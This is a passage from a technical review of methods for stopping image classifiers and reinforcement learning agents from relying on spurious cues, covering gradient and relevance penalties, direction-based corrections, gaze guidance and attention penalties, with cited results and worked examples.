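Unlike changing the reward, deleting the opponent's paddle from the policy's input guarantees that moving the opponent cannot change the agent's action unless it also changes the ball's path. The policy then receives only the ball and the agent's own paddle, so the guarantee holds in every state, including untested ones, and no relevance map is needed to confirm it.

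The guarantee covers only information that has been removed. Delfosse and colleagues mention a milder correction, stopping the agent from computing the vertical distance between the two paddles, but a neural network can still work out that distance if the opponent's vertical position is in the input. In a game with several spurious cues, an agent that loses one may also start relying on another. This is unlikely to be a serious problem in Pong because it has so few objects.

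The method also needs a reliable list of objects. In a separate test, Delfosse and colleagues made the object extractor miss 5% of objects and added random errors to the positions, typically about 3 pixels. Agents that used the neural network instead of the tree still learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo, but the researchers did not repeat the Pong correction with these errors. Some important features, such as maze walls, also don't fit naturally into a list of objects.

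Even with a perfect list of objects, someone must decide how to describe them. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml et al., 2026) compared agents that received each object's position on the screen with agents that received its position relative to a chosen object, such as the player's paddle in Pong. With the same kind of network, the agents given screen positions lost 30% of their performance across altered versions of ten Atari games, while those given relative positions lost 4%. This improvement didn't require deleting any objects. But a person still had to choose the reference object, and the researchers assumed perfect object extraction.

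Someone also has to know which inputs are irrelevant, and in Pong the opponent's position is useful for aiming. Deleting it removes this good use along with the bad one, which did no measurable harm against an opponent that always follows the same program. Against a person, or a program that guards against steep shots, an agent that cannot see its opponent might be at a disadvantage. Delfosse and colleagues did not test their corrected agents against other opponents.

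Such tests are becoming easier to run. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules and move objects directly. An agent that receives object positions can train for 100 million steps in under 17 minutes on one graphics processor. Researchers could shift the opponent's paddle by a fixed distance to see whether an agent follows it, or retrain agents with one input removed at a time.

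Deleting an input is least suitable when the input is misleading in some states and essential in others, like the car in front in Gajcin and Dusparic's traffic example. Correcting the agent then requires a method that discourages the wrong use of the input but keeps it available.

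## Penalising the wrong reasons in image classifiers

Methods that discourage the use of an input without deleting it began with image classifiers. Most descend from the method introduced in *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), which adds a penalty to the training loss, the number that training is meant to minimise. The penalty grows when the model responds to parts of the image that a person has marked as irrelevant.

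### The gradient penalty

For one image, the loss is

loss = classification error + λ₁ · Σᵢ (Aᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ)² + λ₂ · Σⱼ θⱼ²

Here xᵢ is pixel i, and Aᵢ is 1 if someone marked that pixel as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. S is the sum of the model's log probabilities for the classes. ∂S/∂xᵢ is the gradient of S with respect to that pixel, so the λ₁ term is large when the model is sensitive to marked pixels. The λ₂ term is standard weight decay, which keeps the network's weights θ small.

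Suppose a model scores "up" in Pong as w₁·ball + w₂·paddle, and the two heights are always equal in training. Any weights that add up to 1 then fit the data equally well. Weight decay alone settles on 0.5 each, because that makes w₁² + w₂² smallest. If we mark the paddle as irrelevant, the penalty adds λ₁w₂², and the best weights become

w₁ = (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ + 2λ₂), w₂ = λ₂ / (λ₁ + 2λ₂)

When λ₁ is eight times λ₂, these are 0.9 and 0.1. The penalty breaks a tie that the data could not, although the paddle keeps a little influence.

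Ross and colleagues could instead have required large gradients on the relevant pixels. They decided against this because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and the gradients should often be small when an input is far from the model's decision boundary. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked pixels, since people may mark them imprecisely.

λ₁ is hard to choose because the usual practice is to try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out data, which favours a model that uses the spurious cue if the held-out data contains it too. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the classification error are about the same size. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a much larger value the penalty far outweighed the classification error and the model did no better than guessing.

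Their main test, Decoy MNIST, uses pictures of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. In the training pictures, the shade of the square reveals the digit (a 3 always comes with a shade of 180), while in the test pictures the shade is random. An ordinary network got 99.6% right in training and 55% in the test. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as the network achieves on digits without squares.

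Marking a small share of the images may be enough, which would save a lot of work. In a toy dataset where two different rules gave the right answer, the network always learned the same one. Penalising the pixels used by that rule made the network learn the other. This required marking about 5% of the images, or just 50 images (0.2%) if every training batch included some of them. The markings may not need to be precise either. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) reports that a few rough boxes can reduce reliance on spurious features about as well as guidance from language.

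### Finding other rules without a mask

Ross and colleagues also proposed a procedure for cases where nobody knows what to mark.

1. Train a model with no penalty.
2. In each training image, mark the pixels whose gradient is at least two thirds as large as the largest one.
3. Train a new model with a penalty on the marked pixels.
4. Add the pixels that the new model relies on to the mask, and repeat until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

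This produces several models that are accurate for different reasons, and an expert picks the one whose reasons make sense. On the toy dataset, the first two models used the two valid rules and the third did no better than chance. On Decoy MNIST, the second model matched the accuracy of a network trained on images without the squares, but by the last round some models had partly gone back to using the squares.

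The procedure penalises whatever reasons the previous models used, including good ones. If the first model had used the right rule, the second would be worse, so a person still has to recognise which rule is right.

### A biologist corrects a plant classifier

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, put a person into the training loop. The model picks an image, predicts its class and shows which parts of the image it used. The person corrects the prediction, the explanation or both, and training continues with the correction. Correcting the explanation matters most when the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, because ordinary feedback would only confirm the prediction.

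They tried this on discs cut from healthy and fungus-infected sugar beet leaves and laid on agar, a nutrient jelly. A network given hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than a colour photograph, distinguished healthy from infected leaves with 99% accuracy. Explanations of its predictions showed that it used the agar to identify infected leaves, even when the leaves had visible spots. The agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently.

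A plant biologist reviewed the explanations and judged that the background was never a valid reason for a classification. The researchers therefore marked everything outside the leaf and retrained the network with the gradient penalty. All the existing test images contained the telltale agar, so they made images without it by replacing the background with a uniform average. The table gives balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%.

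| Images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, unchanged | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, background replaced by the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background replaced by the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |
| Ordinary colour, unchanged | 89% | 87% |

The correction appears to do harm on the unchanged images because the agar in the test images also reveals the answer. With the two replacement backgrounds, it produced gains of 6 and 32 points. Part of the larger gain may come from how unusual the new background is, since that would cause more errors in a network that uses the background than in one that doesn't.

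The correction failed on ordinary colour images, where the network kept using the background to some extent at every setting the researchers tried. Their explanation is that the corrected hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths that colour photographs do not record. A penalty can make a model use a better reason only if the input contains one that the model can learn.

Schramowski and colleagues also corrected a network that recognised horses by the source tag in PASCAL VOC photographs, the shortcut that Lapuschkin and colleagues had found in an older classifier. After the correction, its explanations no longer highlighted the tag, and its accuracy on five classes fell from 78% to 73%. Some loss is expected, since the horse photographs in the test set carry the tag too, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the loss was due to the tag.

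Counterexamples are an alternative that does not require gradients. When the person marks part of an image as irrelevant, the computer adds copies to the training data with that part scrambled and the label unchanged. On pictures of clothing with misleading grey squares, one copy per image raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%, and three copies raised it to 85%, the same as the gradient penalty. These are best-case numbers because a program simulated the person and always gave complete and correct feedback.

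### Training on LRP maps

For the plants, Schramowski and colleagues applied the penalty to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This layer represents larger visual structures but roughly preserves their positions. Bassi and colleagues warn that such penalties assume that a position in a late layer mostly carries information from the same position in the image, and that a network can easily learn to violate this assumption once training optimises the late layer's map. The background could then influence the decision through positions that look like foreground.

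LRP avoids the assumption by following relevance all the way back to the pixels. The classifier ISNet (Implicit Segmentation Neural Network) uses LRP during training. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the training procedure computes an LRP map for each image, separates the foreground from the background with a mask, and penalises the magnitude of the background's relevance, since positive and negative relevance could otherwise cancel. The procedure applies the epsilon rule in every layer except the first. Because this rule suppresses noise, training converged even in very deep networks, which it had not done when the penalty used the gradient multiplied by the input.

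Bassi and colleagues list three drawbacks of all such background penalties. First, the training images need masks. Second, the penalty has to be balanced against the classification error, which they believe takes careful tuning on data where the cue no longer holds. Third, the penalty does not address cues on the object itself, such as its colour.

Their later method needs no masks. It starts from a teacher, a model that already does the task without the shortcut, and trains a second model, the student, to produce the same LRP maps. The loss compares the teacher's map T with the student's map S:

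d = Σ|T − S| / √(Σ|T| · Σ|S|)

Suppose the teacher assigns a relevance of 8 to the ball and 0 to the paddle. A student that assigns 4 to each gets a loss of 8/8 = 1, and one that assigns all 8 to the paddle gets 16/8 = 2. The full method also compares blurred, smaller versions of the maps, which are easier to match. Half of the comparisons use explanations of the teacher's top class and the other half use explanations of a random different class, so the student also learns why the teacher rejects an answer.

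The student can learn the whole task from this loss without having to predict the training labels, so no classification error encourages it to use the cue. On digits with misleading colours, such students got 98.2% right when the colours changed. Students trained to copy the teacher's internal features got 92.1%, and a method that looks for rules that hold across several groups of training data got 60.2%. On COCO-on-Places, which shows objects against misleading scenery, accuracy dropped by 4.4 points when the scenery changed, compared with 15.1 and 52.1 points for the other two methods.

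A suitable teacher can be hard to find. Bassi and colleagues suggest a large vision-language model such as CLIP, which is robust because its training data is very varied, or a slower system that removes the cue from each image before classifying it. If neither exists for a task, the method can't be used.

### Finding the cue inside the network

Some cues cannot be outlined. A change in brightness, for example, affects every pixel, so a mask for it would cover the whole image. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) therefore looks for the cue in the network's hidden activations. Its method, Class Artifact Compensation, only requires someone to sort some images by whether they have the cue.

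The method trains a simple linear classifier to separate the activations of the two groups at one layer. The classifier's weights form a direction v, of length 1, that stands for the cue. The method can then move any image's activations a to a chosen position along v and leave everything else as it was:

a′ = a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v

The formula's effect depends on the reference point z. In the augmentative version, z is the average of the images with the cue, so the formula adds the cue. The researchers apply it to randomly chosen images of every class while the later layers continue training, so the cue stops predicting any one class. In the projective version, z is the average of the images without the cue, so the formula removes the cue from each new image and the network needs no further training.

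For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, v = (0, 1), and the second neuron's average activation is 5 with the cue and 1 without it. The projective version changes an activation of (3, 5) to (3, 1). The augmentative version changes (3, 1) to (3, 5) and keeps the label.

In a first test, Anders and colleagues coloured a fifth of the training images of one digit. When every test digit had that colour, some networks fell to 10% accuracy. They then trained the networks further with the colour spread over all ten digits, and all the networks did almost as well on coloured digits as on ordinary ones, about 99%. Results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were mixed. Accuracy on pictures overlaid with a jigsaw pattern recovered to about 50%, while a watermark common in pictures of garbage trucks had hardly affected the network even before the further training.

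Their skin lesion experiment shows how such tests can make a method look better than it is. Coloured plasters appear only beside one kind of benign mole in the training data, so a network may take a plaster as a sign that a lesion is harmless. When the researchers added the plaster direction v to the activations of one middle layer, the average probability of the right diagnosis fell from 0.97 to 0.30. Projection brought it back to 0.96, but projection removes v by construction, so it was bound to undo most of a change along v. This recovery doesn't show whether v represents plasters. Relevance maps suggested that at this layer v also covered parts of the mole, and that a later layer separated the two much better.

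The best layer for a correction therefore depends on the cue. Simple marks such as borders were easiest to remove near the input, while more complex cues, such as the mannequin heads in pictures of stoles, were easiest to remove deeper in the network. Some cues remained entangled with other features at every layer. In a dataset of faces where mostly men wore shirt collars, the collar direction also captured uncovered ears. Projection did not reliably suppress collars on women, and it lowered overall accuracy.

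Anders and colleagues point out a more basic limit of projection, which is that it leaves the network's weights unchanged. The network therefore cannot learn a better reason and cannot be expected to generalise better. They see projection mainly as a way to estimate how well a model does without the cue.

### Penalising sensitivity to a direction

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, combine the gradient penalty with Class Artifact Compensation. Their loss is

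L = (∇ₐf · h)²

where ∇ₐf is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the activations of one layer, and h is the direction of the cue. The loss is zero when a small step along h leaves the output unchanged. All layers up to this one stay frozen during training, because h would otherwise lose its meaning.

They also changed how to find the direction. Suppose the cue adds 1 to neuron 1 and nothing to neuron 2, and the same random noise affects both. The true direction is (1, 0). A classifier does best by subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1, since this cancels the noise, so its direction is (1, −1), which is 45 degrees off. Dreyer and colleagues instead measure how each neuron's activation varies with the presence of the cue:

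h = Σ (a − average a)(t − average t)

where t is 1 for images with the cue and 0 for the rest. Neuron 2 does not vary with the cue, so with enough images its entry is close to zero. In tests where the researchers inserted the cue themselves and knew the true direction, the similarity between h and the true direction was over 90%, compared with less than 60% for directions from classifiers.

The table shows the accuracy of one network, VGG-16, on images that contain a misleading cue. The hidden message consists of tiny changes in pixel values that are hard for people to see. In the face photographs, where the network has to recognise blonde hair, collars mostly appear on people with dark hair.

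| Correction | Brighter hand X-rays | Hidden message in skin images | Timestamp on photographs | Collars in face photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 34.9% | 43.5% | 82.8% |
| Gradient penalty with a mask | 49.8% | 42.8% | 49.6% | 91.2% |
| Projecting the direction out | 77.4% | 49.0% | 62.6% | 60.8% |
| Adding the direction in training | 69.0% | 49.5% | 60.9% | 90.4% |
| Penalising the direction | 77.7% | 57.0% | 62.6% | 92.6% |

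The masked penalty did not help with brightness, where the mask had to cover the whole X-ray, but it worked well for collars. Projection did badly on the faces and also reduced accuracy on faces without collars from 93.7% to 56.6%. Penalising the direction came first or tied for first on every cue. It lowered accuracy on images without the cue by at most two points with VGG-16, but by up to 5.5 points with two other networks.

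It also adds less to VGG-16's training time, about 20% compared with 73% for the masked penalty, and it can apply to one class at a time. Dreyer and colleagues used it to teach a network to ignore timestamps when recognising tench, a kind of fish, and the network still recognised digital clocks as well as before. Both versions of Class Artifact Compensation made the network worse at recognising clocks and similar objects, because they treat timestamps as irrelevant to every class.

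### Unstable gradients and poor masks

The gradient penalty depends only on the model's gradients at the training images. Suppose a model's score is ball + 10·max(0, paddle − 0.9), and the paddle never rises above 0.8 in training. The gradient for the paddle is then zero in every training image, and so is the penalty. But if the paddle reaches 1.0, the score rises by 1.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address this by penalising the largest gradient anywhere near the training image:

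penalty = λ · max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

Here m is the mask, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and ξ is a change smaller than ε that affects only the marked pixels. In the example, with the paddle at 0.8 and ε set to 0.2, an increase of more than 0.1 would reveal the gradient of 10 above 0.9.

Computing the exact maximum is intractable for large networks, so the researchers tried three approximations. One takes the worst of several random changes, and another searches for a bad change step by step. Both can miss the worst case. The third uses interval arithmetic to calculate an upper limit on the maximum by tracking the lowest and highest value each neuron could take.

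The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst. This is typically the subgroup where relying on the cue gives the wrong label. The combined method, from earlier work by Heo and colleagues (2023), also limits how much the output can change when the marked pixels change.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Skin lesions | Plant images |
|---|---|---|---|
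| No correction | 22.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Combined method | 88.1% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Largest gradient, random changes | 88.9% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| Largest gradient, search | 89.5% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| Largest gradient, upper limit | 94.7% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

Only the upper limit beat the combined method on all three datasets, and on skin lesions its lead was far smaller than the variation between training runs. The upper limit is also hard to use on large networks. The researchers report no results for it on the larger pre-trained models, and its accuracy dropped quickly when they changed the number of layers. Smoothing the gradient with SmoothGrad is much simpler but made no difference on Decoy MNIST (85.3%).

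Ghitu and colleagues also damaged the masks on purpose. On Decoy MNIST, the upper-limit version performed about as well with most of the masks missing as with all of them, and its performance collapsed only when there were none. Wrong masks did more harm than missing ones. Enlarging the masks was worst, since an enlarged mask also penalises pixels that the model needs, while shrinking them had little effect. When it is unclear where a cue ends, marking too little is therefore safer than marking too much.

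When they removed masks but kept weight decay at its usual setting, the older methods' accuracy on Decoy MNIST did not change, but accuracy fell quickly when they changed weight decay. They suspect that weight decay, rather than the penalty on explanations, may have produced much of the improvement in earlier studies. Weight decay can't explain all of the improvement reported by Ross and colleagues, who used the same weight decay with and without the penalty and still saw accuracy rise from 55% to about 96%. Even so, a study of a new penalty should include a run with the same weight decay and no masks.

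### Choosing between the methods

The comparisons above all come from researchers who proposed one of the methods, so small differences between the methods deserve little weight. Each method's requirements are a more dependable guide for choosing between them.

| Method | What a person has to provide | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on gradients or LRP relevance | Outlines of the irrelevant area in some images | Full training or fine-tuning |
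| Counterexamples | The irrelevant area and something to put in its place | Further training on more images |
| Copying a teacher's LRP maps | A teacher that doesn't use the cue | Full training of a new model |
| Adding or penalising a direction | A label saying which images contain the cue | Further training of the later layers |
| Projecting a direction out | The same labels | None |

A mask is the most direct way to identify a cue that occupies a definite area. The area can differ between images, as it did with the squares in random corners, as long as a person or a program can find it each time. Because each image has its own mask, a penalty on gradients can also treat the same object as irrelevant in one image but not in another. Penalising a direction can make exceptions for whole classes, which is less precise.

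Labels are the practical choice for a cue with no definite area, such as brightness or a camera's colour cast, as long as some images lack the cue. If every image of a class contains it, the direction will mix the cue with the class. Copying a teacher still works in that case, and it is the only one of these methods that can remove a cue nobody has identified.

If retraining is impossible, projection is the only option left. It needs to be tested on ordinary images before anyone relies on it, because it can remove far more than the cue. In one of Dreyer and colleagues' networks, it reduced accuracy on clean skin images from 84.2% to 19.7%.

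## Guiding what an agent relies on during training

A relevance penalty needs no new mathematics when the model is an agent. We add it to whatever loss the reinforcement learning method already minimises:

loss = reinforcement learning loss + λ · reliance on irrelevant inputs

Guiding what a model relies on during training is much harder with an agent than with a classifier, because a classifier learns from a fixed set of labelled pictures, while an agent learns from occasional rewards in states that its own policy produces.

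The marks soon go out of date. A Breakout agent sees no tunnels until it has learned to dig them, so marks on its early frames don't cover situations that matter later. Nobody can mark every new frame either, since training takes millions of steps. Ji, Li and colleagues, in *Learning to Explain* (2025), point out that marking every frame would be mostly repetition because successive frames differ so little.

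Relevance maps are mostly noise early in training because the network's weights start out random. They therefore provide little useful information to methods that use them to identify important pixels until the agent has learned something.

The penalty can also interfere with exploration. A network that gives every action the same value on every screen has a gradient of zero everywhere, so its gradient penalty is also zero. In a classifier, the classification error discourages such constant outputs from the first batch. But an untrained Pong agent rarely scores, so the penalty may dominate training for a long time, and the agent may learn to ignore the screen before it learns how to score.

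### A penalty that stopped agents from learning

Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tried an explicit penalty on DQN agents that learned from reward and a trainer's feedback. The trainer judged actions good or bad and drew boxes around the objects that mattered. In one version, Attention-Align, the network produced a heatmap of its attention, and the penalty was the mean squared difference between the heatmap and the boxes. These agents failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five tasks, a taxi game and four Atari games.

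Guan and colleagues suspect that matching the boxes conflicted with seeking reward, and that deep reinforcement learning is too unstable for this kind of loss. They did not test that explanation, and the module that produced the heatmap may have contributed to the failure.

Their own method, EXPAND, leaves the heatmap alone and penalises the agent's behaviour. It blurs everything outside the boxes and charges the agent for any change in its action values:

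penalty = average of |Q(s, a) − Q(blurred s, a)|

The average covers all actions and several strengths of blur. In effect, this turns an intervention test into a training loss. EXPAND agents learned near-optimal play in the taxi game and Pong with about 35% fewer samples than agents trained without the boxes. An object tracker made the marking practical. In 30 minutes of training on a driving game, people gave an average of 2,026 judgements when they also marked boxes, compared with 2,405 when they gave judgements alone.

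However, these boxes would not have corrected the Pong shortcut. In most of the experiments, a program replaced the trainer, and in Pong it marked the ball and both paddles as relevant. The blur therefore never covered the opponent's paddle, and the agent could still follow it.

### Using the agent's own map as the mask

Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, do without human marks altogether. Their agents learn from reward. At each update, the method computes a relevance map for the action value, keeps the most relevant pixels, blacks out the rest, and penalises any change in the value:

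L = (Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a))²

M is 1 for the pixels it keeps and 0 for the others. A second loss trains the network to predict M from a copy of the screen blended with a random photograph, so that the network's features locate the important pixels even when the background is unfamiliar.

Bertoin and colleagues added the two losses to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for continuous actions such as joint movements. The agents learned five simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, always against the same background. After training, the researchers tested them with video in place of the background. A harder test also replaced the ground and removed the shadows. The table gives average returns.

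| Agent | Training scene | New background | New background and ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| SAC with the blackout loss | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| SAC with the prediction loss | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| SAC with both losses | 938 | 906 | 747 |

In the main comparison, the best rival method scored 468 on the harder test. The blackout loss is more informative here than the prediction loss, because it raised the score on the harder test from 126 to 362 without showing the agent any other scenery. Part of the prediction loss's benefit may come from the random photographs.

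Using the agent's own map is risky because the agent may already be using a shortcut. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes reasonably good initial maps. Suppose a Pong agent's score is 0.4·ball + 0.6·paddle, where the ball and the opponent's paddle are both at height 0.8, and the mask keeps only the more relevant input. The full score is 0.8. With the ball blacked out it is 0.48, so the loss is 0.32², or about 0.1. Shifting weight from the ball to the paddle reduces this loss and leaves the score unchanged, so training moves towards a policy that uses the paddle alone. If the weights had started at 0.6 and 0.4, the same loss would have shifted weight to the ball. The method strengthens whichever cue already has more weight, and it does not penalise an agent that relies entirely on the wrong one.

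The video backgrounds were new to the agents, but they do not test for this because the agents had never trained with a background that indicated the right action. Removing shadows does break one natural correlation, since shadows move with the body, but the harder test also changed the ground and background. Another reason for caution is that Bertoin and colleagues used Guided Backpropagation, one of the methods whose maps did not depend on the network's weights in earlier sanity checks. Their losses also work with other kinds of map.

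*Gaze on the Prize* (2025) also guides reward-trained agents without human annotations, using returns to shape where they attend. This method is unlikely to separate a cue from the feature it accompanies if both coincide with high returns throughout training.

### Guides that mark the frames

Ji and colleagues deal with the shortage of marks by training a second network to supply them. People first annotate a few game screens with named concepts, such as the player or the ball, and this guide network learns to reproduce their annotations. It then marks every frame that the agent encounters. The agent, Concept-PPO, learns from reward with the loss

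L = L_RL + ψ · (‖m − m_guide‖² + λ · ‖A − A_guide‖²)

The agent's network divides the screen into small patches. The list m gives how much each patch counts towards the decision, and A gives the concept each remaining patch belongs to. The guide supplies the targets, and ψ and λ set the strength of the two penalties.

The table compares average returns over five test episodes, after five million steps of training.

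| Game | PPO | Concept-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.6 | 20.2 |
| Seaquest | 438 | 770 |
| Space Invaders | 1,040 | 1,232 |
| Enduro | 218 | 336 |
| Assault | 2,852 | 3,415 |
| BattleZone | 17,000 | 28,200 |

Concept-PPO scored higher than ordinary PPO in five games and about the same in Pong, so an agent can still learn with a penalty on its attention. The scores do not isolate the effect of the guidance, though, because Concept-PPO also uses a different kind of network, and there is no comparison with that network trained without the guide. In Assault, the gain is also smaller than the variation between episodes.

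None of these tests made a spurious cue unreliable, because the agents played the same games they had trained on. In Pong, the guidance even treated the known shortcut as correct, since it taught the agent to use the concepts of player, ball and opponent. This can happen because marking an object as relevant does not distinguish good uses of it from bad ones.

A guide can also be wrong about states unlike its training examples. Guan and colleagues tested a related design in which a network predicted the trainer's boxes for new frames and the predicted boxes were used to filter the screen. This helped in Pong but lowered performance in the visually more complex tasks.

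A simulator can provide exact marks because it stores every object's position. *CGGT*, an anonymous manuscript, uses this information to train a simulated robot arm that learns from reward. One network learns to predict which pixels belong to relevant objects, and the agent receives only those pixels. An additional loss trains the agent's features to predict the objects' coordinates. The table shows average returns over eleven tasks as the scenes became less like the training scene. ManiWhere is a recent method for making robots robust to visual changes.

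| Agent | Training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-guided Q-networks | 309 | 154 | 42 | 13 |
| ManiWhere | 314 | 182 | 136 | 109 |
| CGGT | 310 | 263 | 220 | 203 |
| CGGT without the object-mask loss | 228 | 174 | 126 | 112 |

The self-guided agents did nearly as well as the others in training, but their performance collapsed in the hard scenes. This suggests that the earlier gains do not carry over to every task, though the rival method's developers ran the comparison, and on different tasks from Bertoin and colleagues' own. CGGT's design also helped it, because it predicts the object mask from depth readings, which do not change with colour, texture or lighting.

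Even with exact marks, someone still has to choose the right objects to mark. Marking an unnecessary object, such as the robot's base, reduced CGGT's return in hard scenes from 203 to 120, and leaving out a necessary one, such as the gripper's finger, reduced it to 147. On a real arm, CGGT lifted a cube in 48% of attempts, compared with 28% for ManiWhere, and it succeeded 12% to 20% of the time on three harder tasks.

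### Human gaze and a planted cue

Learning from demonstrations avoids most of the difficulties of learning from reward. The frames are fixed, the expert's action serves as the right answer for each one, and the agent does not need to explore. The simplest approach, behaviour cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action, much like a classifier.

Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, add the expert's gaze. An eye tracker recorded where people looked during 1,160 minutes of play in 15 Atari games, so every frame came with marks that took no extra effort. The loss is

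L = L_BC + λ · average of (G − g)²

L_BC is the behaviour cloning loss. The target g is a map with bright spots where the expert looked and fainter spots for neighbouring frames. G shows how active the network's last convolutional layer is at each position. The agent needs no gaze data after training.

The researchers also planted a cue by displaying the previous action in the training images. Experts often repeat an action, so a network can predict many of their choices by copying the display, but it plays badly if it only repeats itself. Experts have no reason to look at the display. GABRIL scored 13.0% more than behaviour cloning on average in the ordinary games and 27.1% more in the games with the display. The next best method that adds a gaze loss gained 5.2% and 12.8%, respectively. The abstract's figure of 179% compares GABRIL's gain with those of other methods and isn't an improvement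 in score.

A larger gain with the display suggests that gaze made the agents less dependent on the display. We can also calculate from the published scores how much lower each method scored with the display than without it.

| Game | Behaviour cloning | GABRIL |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 20% | 2% |
| Q*bert | 58% | 37% |
| Demon Attack | 64% | 61% |
| Up'n Down | 25% | 32% |
| Average of all 15 games | 30% | 22% |

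Gaze prevented about a quarter of the average loss, though the amount varied widely between games. One likely reason it did not prevent more is that the penalty acts on the size of activations, not their effect. The network becomes less active around the display, but the next layer can still amplify the remaining signal with a large weight. Combining GABRIL with a method that randomly drops activations, mostly where the expert did not look, raised the average gain with the display to 32.7%.

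GABRIL also improved driving scores in the simulator CARLA, by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. The researchers chose tasks that seemed likely to contain misleading cues, but did not test the effect of removing any particular cue. They add that gaze does not address cues spread over time, such as a previous action that a network can infer from a sequence of frames.

If the same loss were used while the agent learned from reward, marks would again be missing, because the agent would reach states that no expert had visited. Recordings can still help before that stage. *Gaze on the Prize* cites earlier work that used human-marked maps to pretrain a robot's vision network before training with reward.

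### Penalties for models that click and answer questions

The screen-clicking work in *Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is also closer to learning from demonstrations than from reward. It trains models on correct answers and intervenes only when the most important part of the image lies outside a region that a person has marked.

1. Divide the image into 50 regions and search for a small set that is enough to support the model's answer.
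2. If the most influential region lies mostly outside the human mark, add its influence to the loss.
3. Add a smaller charge if further regions outside the mark contribute more than a set allowance.

The method runs this check only every few training steps and, for image classifiers, only when the model is right and confident. The model incurs no penalty for using regions inside the mark, or regions outside it that are not too important. On photographs with outlined objects, one classifier was 51.5% accurate with ordinary training, 53.7% with the original gradient penalty and 56.9% with the new method. However, the search lengthened each pass through the data from 43 seconds to almost eight minutes for another classifier.

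Chen and colleagues then trained a multimodal model, which takes both images and text, to click the right place on an Android screen, using boxes around the correct buttons as the marks. The share of successful clicks rose from 84.61% to 89.23%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 65 tasks, in which case the improvement would be three clicks. The tests did not include a misleading cue, so even a larger gain would not show that the model had stopped relying on a shortcut. Chen and colleagues leave using such a signal in reinforcement learning to future work.

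*Attend to Evidence* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies an explicit penalty to models trained by reward. The models answer questions about images and earn a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Other models first draw boxes around the parts of each image that support the answer. Because the images come from a fixed collection, these boxes never go out of date, which is a large advantage over training in a game.

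The method, EASE, penalises attention, meaning the weights that determine how much a layer draws on each part of the image. (Beylier and colleagues' attention profiles measured relevance instead.) The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's attention P and a target T that lies mostly inside the boxes:

penalty = Σ P · log(P / T)

Suppose the evidence fills one of four equal regions, and T is 0.925 there and 0.025 in each of the others. The penalty is 1.40 when attention is spread evenly and falls to 0.22 when 70% of it is on the evidence. The penalty applies only to correct answers, because a wrong answer gives no good example of how to use the evidence.

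Across three models, EASE improved average benchmark scores by 2.5 to 3.1 points over training with reward alone. On three benchmarks used for closer tests, one model averaged 79.6 with reward alone and 81.8 with EASE. Applying the penalty to wrong answers as well lowered the EASE average to 78.4, and placing the boxes randomly lowered it to 76.2, so both forms of poor guidance did worse than reward alone.

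Hu and colleagues also tested whether the model relied on the evidence by covering it. Accuracy fell from 79.0% to 19.6% for the model with ordinary training and from 82.3% to 10.9% for the model trained with EASE. Covering an equally large area elsewhere lowered accuracy by 5.6 and 6.2 points, respectively, so the EASE model relied more on the evidence but apparently no less on the rest of the image. When the researchers instead suppressed attention to the evidence in the layer that EASE trains, the EASE model's accuracy fell by only 7.9 points. Most of the useful information must therefore reach the answer by other routes, which limits what a penalty on that layer can control.

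Several newer methods guide such models through the reward or the way training assigns credit. When an answer is correct, *Faithful-MR1* (2026) rewards the model for attending to the image at the words whose predictions change when the evidence is masked. *VAttnPO* (2026) uses the model's own attention when given the correct answer as a reference, so it needs no marked regions. *NAS-PO* (2026) also addresses the problem that a reward for the final answer leaves the model's use of the image unsupervised.

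Explicit penalties on what an agent relies on remain rare in reinforcement learning, especially for agents that act in an environment. Attention-Align and Concept-PPO penalise attention in games, and CGGT trains a robot's object mask. The best-known corrections for classifiers penalise gradients or LRP relevance, but none of these three methods does. Researchers tested only one method in the table against a planted cue, and that method learns from demonstrations.

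| Method | Learns from | Source of guidance | Test of a misleading cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-Align | Reward and feedback | Boxes around objects | None |
| Saliency-guided Q-networks | Reward | The agent's own map | New scenery only |
| Concept-PPO | Reward | A guide trained on a few frames | None |
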